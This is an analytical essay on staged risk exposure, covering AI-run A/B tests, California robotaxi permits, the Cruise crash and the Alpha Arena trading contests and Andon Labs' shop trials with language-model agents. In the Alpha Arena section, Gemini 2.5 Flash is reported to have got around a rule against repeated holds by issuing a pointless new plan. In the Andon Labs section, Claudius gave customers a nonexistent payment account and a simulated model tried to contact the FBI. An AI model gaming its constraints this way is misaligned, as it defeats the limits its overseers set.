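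Another way to avoid exposing real users is to simulate them. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) proposes running whole experiments on AI agents and checks the method against real past results. If such simulations predict well enough, they could screen ideas before live tests. But a simulation that has learned from ordinary changes may be least reliable for the unusual ones that produce most of the gain. Bing's offline screening shows how many good ideas a weak predictor can reject.

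Agents have also begun to produce the ideas. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes one that writes strategies for a recommendation system, tests them on live users and uses the results to choose what to try next. Human experts can block a strategy that threatens the whole system, but they don't judge whether it will be beneficial. This fits the fat-tails argument, since people are poor at predicting which ideas will succeed. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that helps people find, check and diagnose results, while people still make the final decision on launches.

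When experiments take few resources, a good idea is less likely to be rejected too early. In *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), an AI system changed a search-ranking model and tested the changes offline. Two versions of a new design looked like failures. Because another attempt took few resources, the system tried a different learning rate, which controls how fast a model adjusts during training, and the measured gain rose from 0.068% to 0.159%. A team that needed far more resources for each experiment might well have dropped the design.

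But if an agent generates 1,000 useless ideas and tests each at the 5% level, about 50 will pass by luck. Some may also raise the metric through a bug, which is why *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* concludes that code audits are essential. Its online test combined many changes, so it couldn't show which ones helped. A company should also re-estimate the tail for an agent's ideas, because Bing's figure is based on proposals from its engineers.

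Results can also go out of date. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026), which concerns the computing systems that run AI agents, notes that new tools and user behaviour can undermine a version that passed its tests on an earlier workload. A learning agent also changes between steps, so good results at 5% may describe a different system from the one that reaches 50%. Li and colleagues' method failed when a feature deteriorated in this way. The designer can freeze the agent during each step, which keeps the evidence valid but stops the agent from learning during that time.

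## Robotaxis in California: staged permits and rare accidents

California allows driverless taxis onto its roads in stages, much as websites release new features. But public regulators control the stages, a crash can't be undone, and the worst harm is so rare that a trial can run for years without showing how likely it is.

### The permit ladder

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies to have a permit to run autonomous cars on public roads. The first permit covers tests with a safety driver, who sits in the car ready to take control. The second allows tests with nobody at the wheel. The third, a deployment permit, lets the public use the cars outside a test.

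The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately decides whether the cars may carry passengers and whether the company may charge them. It has four programmes, which Inside Global Tech's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* (2022) compares:

| CPUC programme | Safety driver in the car | Fares | Rides shared by strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Yes | No | No |
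| Driverless pilot | No | No | No |
| Drivered deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless deployment | No | Yes | Yes |

A company in a pilot needs the matching DMV testing permit, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. To carry passengers without a safety driver, it must also submit a passenger safety plan.

These steps limit exposure in different ways. A safety driver can prevent a crash that the software would have caused. Charging fares gives the company a reason to offer far more rides, though it doesn't make any single ride more dangerous.

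In April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules that require a company to drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before it can test without one. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the company then needs another 50,000 driverless miles before deployment. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles at each stage, and heavy trucks face stricter requirements. The company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the car is safe enough. Police can now send the manufacturer a formal notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis did not change.

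### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small chance F of a failure in every mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below F, the test must be long enough that a car with rate F would get through it only 5% of the time:

(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − F) is about −F when F is small. Conversely, after n miles with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

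Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to American road deaths. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death would extend the test to about 435 million miles. They made the same calculation for injuries and crashes:

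| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles needed to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles needed to show that the car is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the car really is 20% better and allows a 20% chance that the test fails to show it.

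A pilot of two million miles without a crash would therefore be good evidence that the car crashes no more often than people do, but it would show only that the car's death rate is below about 140 times the human rate. The 50,000 miles California requires are too few even to assess crashes, because a crash-free record over that distance is consistent with more than 30 times the human crash rate. A car 100 times as deadly as a human driver would have about a 95% chance of completing those miles without killing anyone. The requirement can identify a car that crashes constantly, but other evidence is needed to show that a car rarely kills people.

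*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises mileage estimates of this kind for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection applies to estimates for much safer cars, but not to the 275 million figure, which doesn't rely on a bell curve. For a car that prevented 80% of deaths, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the last row would give 177 million miles, fewer than the 275 million needed for a car with no deaths. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

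Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulation and other kinds of testing, along with pilot programs and regulations that change as evidence arrives. Even then, some uncertainty about deaths would remain when the public started using the cars.

### Cruise expands, and a car drags a pedestrian

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. At first it could charge only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., as Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023) reported, and only in part of the city. On 10 August 2023, the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. San Francisco tried to block the decision, according to Davis Wright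 Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The city had wanted the companies to meet safety requirements first and then expand in increments, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023).

On the evening of 2 October, a woman walked into a crosswalk against the signal and paused in the path of a Nissan. Its driver hit her without braking first and later fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane, which began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. The car stopped briefly, then started moving again to pull over, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

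Cruise (2024) filed the engineering firm Exponent's analysis of the crash with the CPUC, along with an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent found that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. The car then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Just before the impact, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the software wrongly recorded a collision from the side. The programmed response was to pull over into the outermost lane, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but the software didn't register this because of a map error. An attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and stayed put to investigate.

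Pulling over was meant to be a safe fallback, like returning to the old controller in a data centre, but here it caused further harm. A test that measured only collision avoidance would have missed the fault.

Cruise's earlier record was too short to show how often its cars would injure pedestrians. This was the first such injury in more than five million miles. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have roughly one crash that injures a pedestrian every 2.9 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about an 18% chance of driving five million miles without such a crash.

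### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day, Cruise staff briefed the mayor's office, the DMV and the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed it. Connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed it out. In a fourth meeting, the video played properly, and the city's transport, police and fire officials asked about what they saw.

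Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA within hours but did not give it to the DMV for ten days. Its first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Journalists saw a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that senior managers had become preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the original collision and did not mention the Nissan.

The law firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and did not interview the regulators. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the dragging, according to a headline carried with AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

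On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) gives two main reasons: the cars were not safe for the public, and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the decision returned it to the first permit stage.

### Why the programme ended

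The physical harm was grave, but it fell on one person, and engineers could identify and correct the faults behind the dragging. The loss of trust affected the whole company, because the DMV could no longer rely on Cruise to report its own failures and had little basis without those reports for judging whether the remaining cars were safe. The DMV also had safety concerns, so it might have suspended Cruise even after a full account of the crash. Quinn Emanuel nevertheless blamed the suspension directly on how Cruise had dealt with its regulators.

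Cruise's co-founders and nine other leaders left, and the company laid off 24% of its workforce, as CBT News reported. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. GM (2024) did not mention the crash in its explanation, but said that expanding the service would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market, and that it expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

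Cruise was already very expensive. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) puts GM's investment since 2016 at more than $10 billion. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* gives a lower figure of $2.4 billion, citing securities filings, but also reports more than $10 billion in operating losses and less than $500 million in revenue. The loss of trust clearly ended driverless service in California. It probably contributed to GM's withdrawal by halting Cruise's growth while competitors expanded, though GM might have given up on such a costly business anyway.

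The fine was tiny compared with those sums. A risk budget that counted only injuries, repairs and penalties would have missed most of what Cruise stood to lose. One permit covered the entire driverless fleet, and the DMV could suspend it immediately. Running fewer cars would have reduced the number of crashes, but one badly reported crash could still have shut down the whole service.

### Waymo's slower start

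Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving project, which had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, almost always with trained operators in the cars. Waymo reached its first million miles without a driver only in early 2023. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions over that distance that were serious enough for drivers to report to the police. Before the August vote, Waymo charged no fares in San Francisco, and its public service left out the north-east of the city, according to Bloomberg's *Google's Waymo, Cruise Get Nod to Expand San Francisco Robotaxis* (2023).

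Waymo's growth then accelerated. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Waymo had driven 127 million driverless miles by September 2025 and 271.3 million by June 2026. Comparing the two companies cannot isolate the effect of Waymo's slow, cautious start, because they also had different technology and different owners. Both companies received broad permission on the same day to charge for rides, so the permit alone doesn't explain why their outcomes differed.

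Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. Its published rates and percentages imply these approximate totals through June 2026:

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
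| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deploys | 437 | 80 | 82% |

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Even with only three serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number extends to about nine, far below 58. The improvement varied by type of crash, with 96% fewer injury crashes than expected between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

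The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo's figures come from federally required crash reports and include crashes regardless of fault. The company publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

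People often don't report minor crashes, so Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers by assuming that police miss 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The serious-injury and airbag comparisons don't use the adjustment, so an error in the 32% estimate cannot explain those results.

The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car would be. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change current road safety. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that used a tougher comparison, human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than that group over 25 million miles. This supports Waymo's case, though the group could still include drunk drivers.

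Waymo counts injuries to anyone involved in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. A robotaxi without passengers has nobody inside to injure, which could lower the count, but the airbag figures show a similar reduction. Remote staff can advise the cars in unusual situations, so the results describe the cars and that support together. The comparison does not adjust for time of day. The results also may not hold elsewhere, since the cities have no appreciable snow and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars have driven only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand.

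Crash counts can also miss dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. In 2025, NHTSA investigated Waymo over cars that had driven past stopped school buses, and the company issued a software recall that December. Any one of these violations could kill a child, but they can continue for months without affecting the injury rate.

Waymo acknowledges that it doesn't yet have enough miles to test whether its cars cause fewer deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would fall just short of their threshold. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but crashes caused by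 people reveal little about faults that only software has, such as the one that made the Cruise car drag a pedestrian.

A larger fleet can reveal some problems quickly. Waymo drove more than half of its total miles after September 2025, and its cars now cover over four million miles a week. In four million miles, they would have about three injury crashes at Waymo's average rate and 15 at the human rate. If a software update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, a week or two of data would probably show it. But an update that doubled only the risk of death could go unnoticed for years.

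### The cost of waiting

If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road also leads to avoidable deaths. *Driving to Safety* warns that this can happen when a test fails to show that a safer car is safer. Waymo cites later RAND modelling that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Early release can also speed up improvement, because developers learn from the additional driving.

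Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days when they drive four million miles a week. By that estimate, halving the fleet for a year would lead to about 23 more such crashes. The calculation assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. Extra miles between rides reduce the benefit, but injury crashes would increase only if robotaxis drove more than five miles for every human mile they replaced. If a passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a train, the trip may replace no human driving and so adds some risk.

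During the first stages, a delay has almost no direct effect on road deaths because the fleet is so small. Human driving leads to about 0.01 deaths per million miles, so even a perfect car could prevent no more than that over the same distance. The potential benefit is much larger later on. If robotaxis halved the death rate on a tenth of American driving, they would save about 1,600 lives a year at 2013 levels. Delaying a pilot by a year could lead to that many more deaths if it also delayed this larger rollout by a year, but far fewer if the company could make up the time later.

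Moving too quickly can also delay the benefits. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that public anger after a crash could stop the whole industry. Suppose an early release brings the large rollout forward by a year but risks a scandal that would delay it by five. The early release saves lives on average only if it adds less than 20 percentage points to the chance of that scandal. After the Cruise crash, the DMV suspended only Cruise, and Waymo continued to grow. That suggests one company's failure need not stop its competitors, though a worse accident might have led to broader restrictions.

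The case for speed is therefore weak when a company wants to skip its first driverless tests, but much stronger once a large fleet has a good record on injuries. A regulator who capped a fleet at 100 cars until it had driven 275 million miles without a death would wait more than 12 years, even if the cars never killed anyone.

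## Language models trading with $10,000 each: Alpha Arena

In Alpha Arena, a series of public contests, the startup Nof1 gives language models real money and lets them trade without human help. Trading systems produce results every few minutes, whereas fatal robotaxi accidents are so rare that companies struggle to measure the worst risks. But luck accounts for so much of the trading results that weeks of trading may reveal little about skill.

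### A fixed stake with few other limits

The first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Nof1 gave $10,000 each to four American models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and two Chinese ones (Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1). *Alpha Arena LATEST* (Nancy, 2025) reports that a test phase with $200 came first, so the stake rose fiftyfold in one step.

The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts follow a coin's price, never expire, and let a trader bet on a rise (going long) or a fall (going short). They also allow leverage. At 20 times leverage, a $1,000 deposit, called the margin, supports a $20,000 position, and a 5% move in the wrong direction uses up the whole deposit.

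According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, software sent each model the same instructions and market data every two or three minutes, along with the state of its own account. The models received no news and no record of their earlier decisions. Their goal was to maximize profit. Each new trade needed a profit target, a stop-loss (a price at which to sell and accept the loss) and a confidence score.

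Nof1 could lose at most the $60,000 it staked across the six accounts, and each model chose how much to bet. *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina, gives a leverage limit of 20 times. At that limit, a model could still lose most of its account in one bad trade.

Doubling the leverage doubles both the average gain and the swings around it, so telling skill from luck takes just as long, although Nof1 argued that leverage speeds up feedback. With a tenth of the leverage, Nof1 could have learned as much about the models' ability to pick trades while risking far less. Leverage is more useful for Nof1's other purpose, testing whether the models could manage risk.

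### One of Claude's trades

Nof1 published one trade in full. At 10:10 a.m. New York time on 19 October, Claude's account was worth $10,259 and held about $12,400 of the coin XRP. Claude then bought contracts on 0.62 bitcoin at a price of $108,026 per bitcoin, with 20 times leverage. The margin was about $3,300, but the position was worth about $67,000, or 6.5 times the account.

Claude set the stop-loss at $106,361, where it would lose about $1,030, a tenth of the account, and the profit target at $111,000, where it would gain about $1,840. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the software called Claude 443 times, and Claude kept the position each time. Bitcoin then reached the target and the position closed automatically. The price had risen by 2.8%, and the trade had added 18% to the account before fees.

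If prices moved at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, bitcoin would have reached the target before the stop-loss about 36% of the time, so one success is weak evidence of skill. The trade also needs a 36% win rate to break even before fees. Claude put its confidence at 0.72, but risking a tenth of the account exceeds the Kelly stake if the true chance of success is below about 42%.

The stop-loss was a weaker limit than the $10,000 stake. In a sudden fall, the sale might have gone through well below $106,361. Claude's XRP position could have lost money at the same time. If both coins had fallen to their stop-losses, the account would have lost about $2,100, or a fifth of its value. The two bets were related, since Claude's exit plan for XRP listed a fall in bitcoin as a reason to sell.

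### Final balances and random trading

Two sets of final balances have been published. The first column below comes from the returns that 新浪网 reports. The second is a list from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, which appears in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Final balance | Founder's list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
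| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,470 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,734 | $4,126 |

For GPT-5, $3,734 is the better figure, because it amounts to a loss of 62.7% and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* also reports a loss of 63%. ForkLog also reports that the contest's own website showed worse results than Azhang's list. Either way, GPT-5 came last and the six accounts together lost between 28% and 30% of their money.

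The results depended heavily on when the contest ended. *Zero alpha* (2025), an independent analysis, notes that DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money around 27 October. A pilot that ended then would have passed both models, although DeepSeek was barely above its starting stake a week later. DeepSeek's balance peaked at more than $23,000 and then fell by over half. A loss cap based on the starting stake does not protect such gains. If Nof1 had stopped any account that fell 25% from its highest balance, DeepSeek might have kept about $17,000, provided it could close its positions in time. But the same rule could have stopped a volatile account before it made most of its gains.

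*Zero alpha* compared the models with a program that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and about as many trades. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model had done by late October. With six independent random traders, there would be a 47% chance that at least one did that well. The true chance is probably lower, because accounts trading the same coins tend to rise and fall together. At the end of the season, no model's result stood out from the random ones.

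The models did behave differently. Claude rarely went short, while Qwen made only 43 trades and Gemini made 238. Some of this behaviour came from the instructions. In early tests, the models traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains, so Nof1 asked for fewer, larger positions, introduced leverage and tied the size of a position to the model's confidence. But confidence appeared unrelated to performance. Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and took the largest positions. It won the season, but with worse luck, the same habits could have lost a great deal.

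### Season 1.5: 32 accounts

The next contest, season 1.5, ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025. Eight models traded contracts that followed the prices of US technology stocks and the Nasdaq index. Each model had four accounts of $10,000, so Nof1 had $320,000 at stake. The accounts differed in their instructions, which ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) and Lu, in *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, describe:

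- New Baseline gave the models market news and a memory.
- Monk Mode told them to preserve capital, manage risk more strictly and trade less.
- Max Leverage forced them to use 20 times leverage on the Nasdaq index and 10 times on individual stocks.
- Situational Awareness showed them their rivals' results and their own rank, and made first place the goal.

Together, the accounts lost about a third of their money, and only six of the 32 made a profit, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). The S&P 500 rose by about 3% over those two weeks, so a general fall in share prices cannot explain the losses.

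Grok 4.20, which entered as an unnamed "mystery model", had four of the six profitable accounts. The website Aigazine reports its returns as 34.59% when it knew its rank, 3.66% in Monk Mode, 1.93% with forced leverage and 0.48% under New Baseline. DeepSeek's Monk Mode account also made money.

Lu's figures in the table come from the accounts' public records, which include test trading before the contest and the nine days after it. The averages are Aigazine's, from shortly after the contest closed.

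| Model | New Baseline | Monk Mode | Average of all four accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +0.5% | +3.7% | +11% |
| GPT-5.1 | −20% | −13% | −11% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −58% | −10% | −36% |
| Qwen3-Max | −41% | −7% | −40% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | −51% | +7% | −41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −54% | −19% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −65% | −11% | |

If all 32 accounts lost a third overall, the Claude, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 accounts must have lost about half their money on average. Qwen and DeepSeek, the only models to make a profit in the first season, each lost about 40%. Those losses are what one would expect if their earlier success had been mostly luck, although the markets and instructions had also changed.

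Monk Mode made the clearest difference. All seven models in the table did better with it, and their average loss fell from 41% to 7%. Lower fees explain only about a sixth of the improvement, and average leverage fell only from 8.8 to 8.1, so the models probably committed less of their accounts to each trade or held positions for less of the time. Monk Mode appears to have given up little upside in this trial, because no New Baseline account in the table gained even 1%. In a strong rally, the same caution could give up much more.

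Instructions limit a model less reliably than the size of its account does. DeepSeek paid 47% more in fees in Monk Mode, which was meant to discourage trading, than under New Baseline. During development, Nof1 also tried barring models from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash got around the rule by issuing an unnecessary new trading plan and then going back to holding.

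### The best of 32 lucky traders

News about the contest focused on the winner. Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading*, reports that a post on X celebrated Grok's success and that Elon Musk, whose company made the model, joked that he could see a way to pay for its computer chips. With 32 accounts, however, the best result can be impressive by luck alone.

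Suppose every account trades at random and final returns follow a bell curve. The expected gap between the best account and the average grows with the number of accounts:

| Number of accounts | Expected best result, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.27 |
| 32 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The best of 32 random accounts would be expected to land 2.07 standard deviations above the average, although a single account has only about a 2% chance of landing that high. If the average return is −33% and the standard deviation is 25 percentage points, roughly the spread among the accounts in Lu's data, the best account would be expected to gain about 19%. With a standard deviation of 33 points, it would be expected to gain about 35%, almost exactly what Grok's best account made.

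Under the narrower spread, at least one of the 32 accounts would gain 34.59% or more by chance about 10% of the time. Aigazine puts the same account at $14,673 at the official close, before extra trading brought it to $13,459. That earlier balance is a gain of 47%, which at least one account would reach by chance only about 2% of the time. A bell curve probably overstates how unusual both results are, because a leveraged account can lose no more than its stake but can occasionally gain much more.

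Grok's profits in all four of its accounts are better evidence of skill than its one large win. If the six profits had been distributed at random among the 32 accounts, the chance that at least one model would profit in all four of its accounts is about one in 300. But this calculation treats the accounts as independent. If Grok tended to make similar trades whatever its instructions, one lucky view of the market could have helped all four. Three of the four gains were also under 4%. Grok may well have been better than its rivals at avoiding losses, but it would need to repeat the result in other markets to show that it can reliably make money.

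Flat Circle, a blog about AI and investing, tracked 11 other contests, according to ThinkAdvisor. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model was profitable in only two. A designer choosing a trading system should therefore look at the median and the full range of results, then test the winner again on new data before giving it more money.

### Why a contest rewards gambling

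Ranking traders by final profit favours those whose results vary most. Suppose a careful trader always earns 2%, while seven rivals gamble and lose 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Each gambler has about a 29% chance of beating 2%, so the careful trader comes first only 9% of the time. It would win more often if the winner were picked at random (one time in eight), even though it is the only trader that makes money on average. The best of the seven gamblers would typically gain about 34%.

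A trader that knows its rank has a reason to take even more risk. Suppose it is $1,000 behind the leader just before the close and can bet $1,500 at even money with a 40% chance of winning. The bet loses $300 on average, but if the leader does nothing, it raises the trader's chance of first place from zero to 40%. If only first place matters, the trader should take the bet. Finishing last with nothing also ranks the same as finishing last with $5,000.

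The leader has the opposite incentive, because it can protect its position by betting less or by copying its closest rival so that they gain or lose together. Knowing their rank can therefore make some traders more cautious and others reckless.

In Season 1.5, under the instruction that revealed rank, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Each model had only one such account, so nobody can tell whether either was responding to its rank or would have traded that way anyway. To find out, Nof1 would need to run many copies of each model, hide the rank from a random half, and compare how much the two groups bet when they were behind.

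A company that runs several agents and expands whichever earns the most creates the same incentive, especially if the agents can see the rankings. It could instead judge them on average profit over many periods and penalize large drawdowns. Nof1 did show the models their Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, but the first season's goal and ranking were still based on profit.

### What paper trading would have missed

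Nof1 could have avoided all financial losses with paper trading, in which a program records imaginary trades at real prices. It chose real money because paper trading cannot fully reproduce the difficulty of getting orders filled or the danger of trading against better-informed traders. Real trades on a public exchange also leave records that outsiders can check.

A simulation that ignored fees could be misleading. In Lu's data, the average account paid about $1,500 in fees under New Baseline and $940 in Monk Mode. Without fees, the same trades in Monk Mode would have shown an average gain of about 2% instead of a 7% loss. A simulation could include fees and estimate the other costs, though those estimates would be less reliable for large orders or thinly traded contracts.

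Paper trading would have revealed many of the problems that Nof1 found, without risking real money. In early tests, several models misread price data that ran from newest to oldest, even though the instructions explained the order. Others behaved inconsistently when Nof1 used "free collateral" and "available cash" to mean the same thing. Paper trading would also have let Nof1 run hundreds of accounts, with a few real ones to check whether the simulated prices and costs were accurate.

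Paper trading should still use live prices. A test on old data can mislead because a language model may have learned during training what happened next. For example, a model tested in 2026 on how it would have traded in March 2020 has already been trained on text about that month's crash.

Testing a narrower skill can also produce clearer evidence. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund that uses language models, tests whether models can predict if earnings estimates will rise or fall. ThinkAdvisor reports that ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025. Such a test can score many predictions separately from the effects of leverage and position size, but a correct prediction makes money only if the market price doesn't already reflect it.

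Language models may also be better at trading than their results in the public contests suggest. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, argues that the same agents should perform better inside a leading hedge fund, where they would have better research and execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has found no trading bot with a lasting advantage, but he expects anyone who builds one to keep it secret, which would leave too few successes in the public record.

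### The next season

Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026. In May, Nof1 raised $15 million in a round co-led by SUI Group. SUI Group says the next season will use Nof1's own models, with web search and more time to reason. After that, Nof1 plans to let the public build trading agents on its platform. According to Sina, Nof1 also intends to run longer contests and compare the models with simple strategies such as buying and holding.

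Those comparisons would help, but one longer season would still provide little evidence about any single model. Suppose a model's true average gain is 5% per contest, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Nof1 would need about 155 independent runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the one-sided 5% level. At $10,000 each, those runs would put $1.55 million at stake.

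## From a simulated shop to a real café: staged exposure at Andon Labs

Nof1 kept the stake at $10,000 per account from one season to the next, while Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, has raised its stakes. In about two years it went from a simulated vending machine to a shop with a three-year lease. The company wants to know when AI systems will be able to acquire money and other resources on their own, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese account of its reasoning. A trial that loses money can therefore still be worth its cost as research, provided that the company could not have learned the same thing from a cheaper one.

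### A simulated year with $500

Andon Labs' first test, Vending-Bench, puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the model starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can. Working without help, it finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The only real money at risk is the cost of computing.

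Early models were erratic. Claude Sonnet 3.5 treated its bank account as hacked and tried to contact the FBI, technews reports. Later models earned thousands of dollars on average, compared with $844 for a human baseline, according to the software company IntuitionLabs.

### An office shop that lost money and missed gains

In early 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed the shop for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, acted as the wholesaler, so people handled every order.

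Under its instructions, Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, though the published version leaves the starting balance blank. That rule limited the total loss but not the loss on any one sale. When an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought a large number and sold them for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value during the trial. A checkout that rejected any price below cost would have prevented those sales.

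Claudius also missed an easy profit of about $85, before delivery costs. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which would have cost $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions. The mistake was recorded only in the chat, and no loss cap would have detected it, because the shop's balance didn't change.

Claudius's shop lost money. Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount even though they made up about 99% of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

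The simulation had provided little evidence that a model could run a real shop, but this step didn't require much because Andon Labs was risking only a fridge full of stock and could end the trial at any time. Unlike the simulation, the trial also exposed the model to customers who bargained, joked and tried to trick it.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) and several changes to how the agent worked:

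- Before it answered a request for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time. Its prices rose and its promised waits grew longer, but both became more realistic.
- Its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item.
- It could create payment links and collect a customer's money before ordering.
- It still had no way to pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase.

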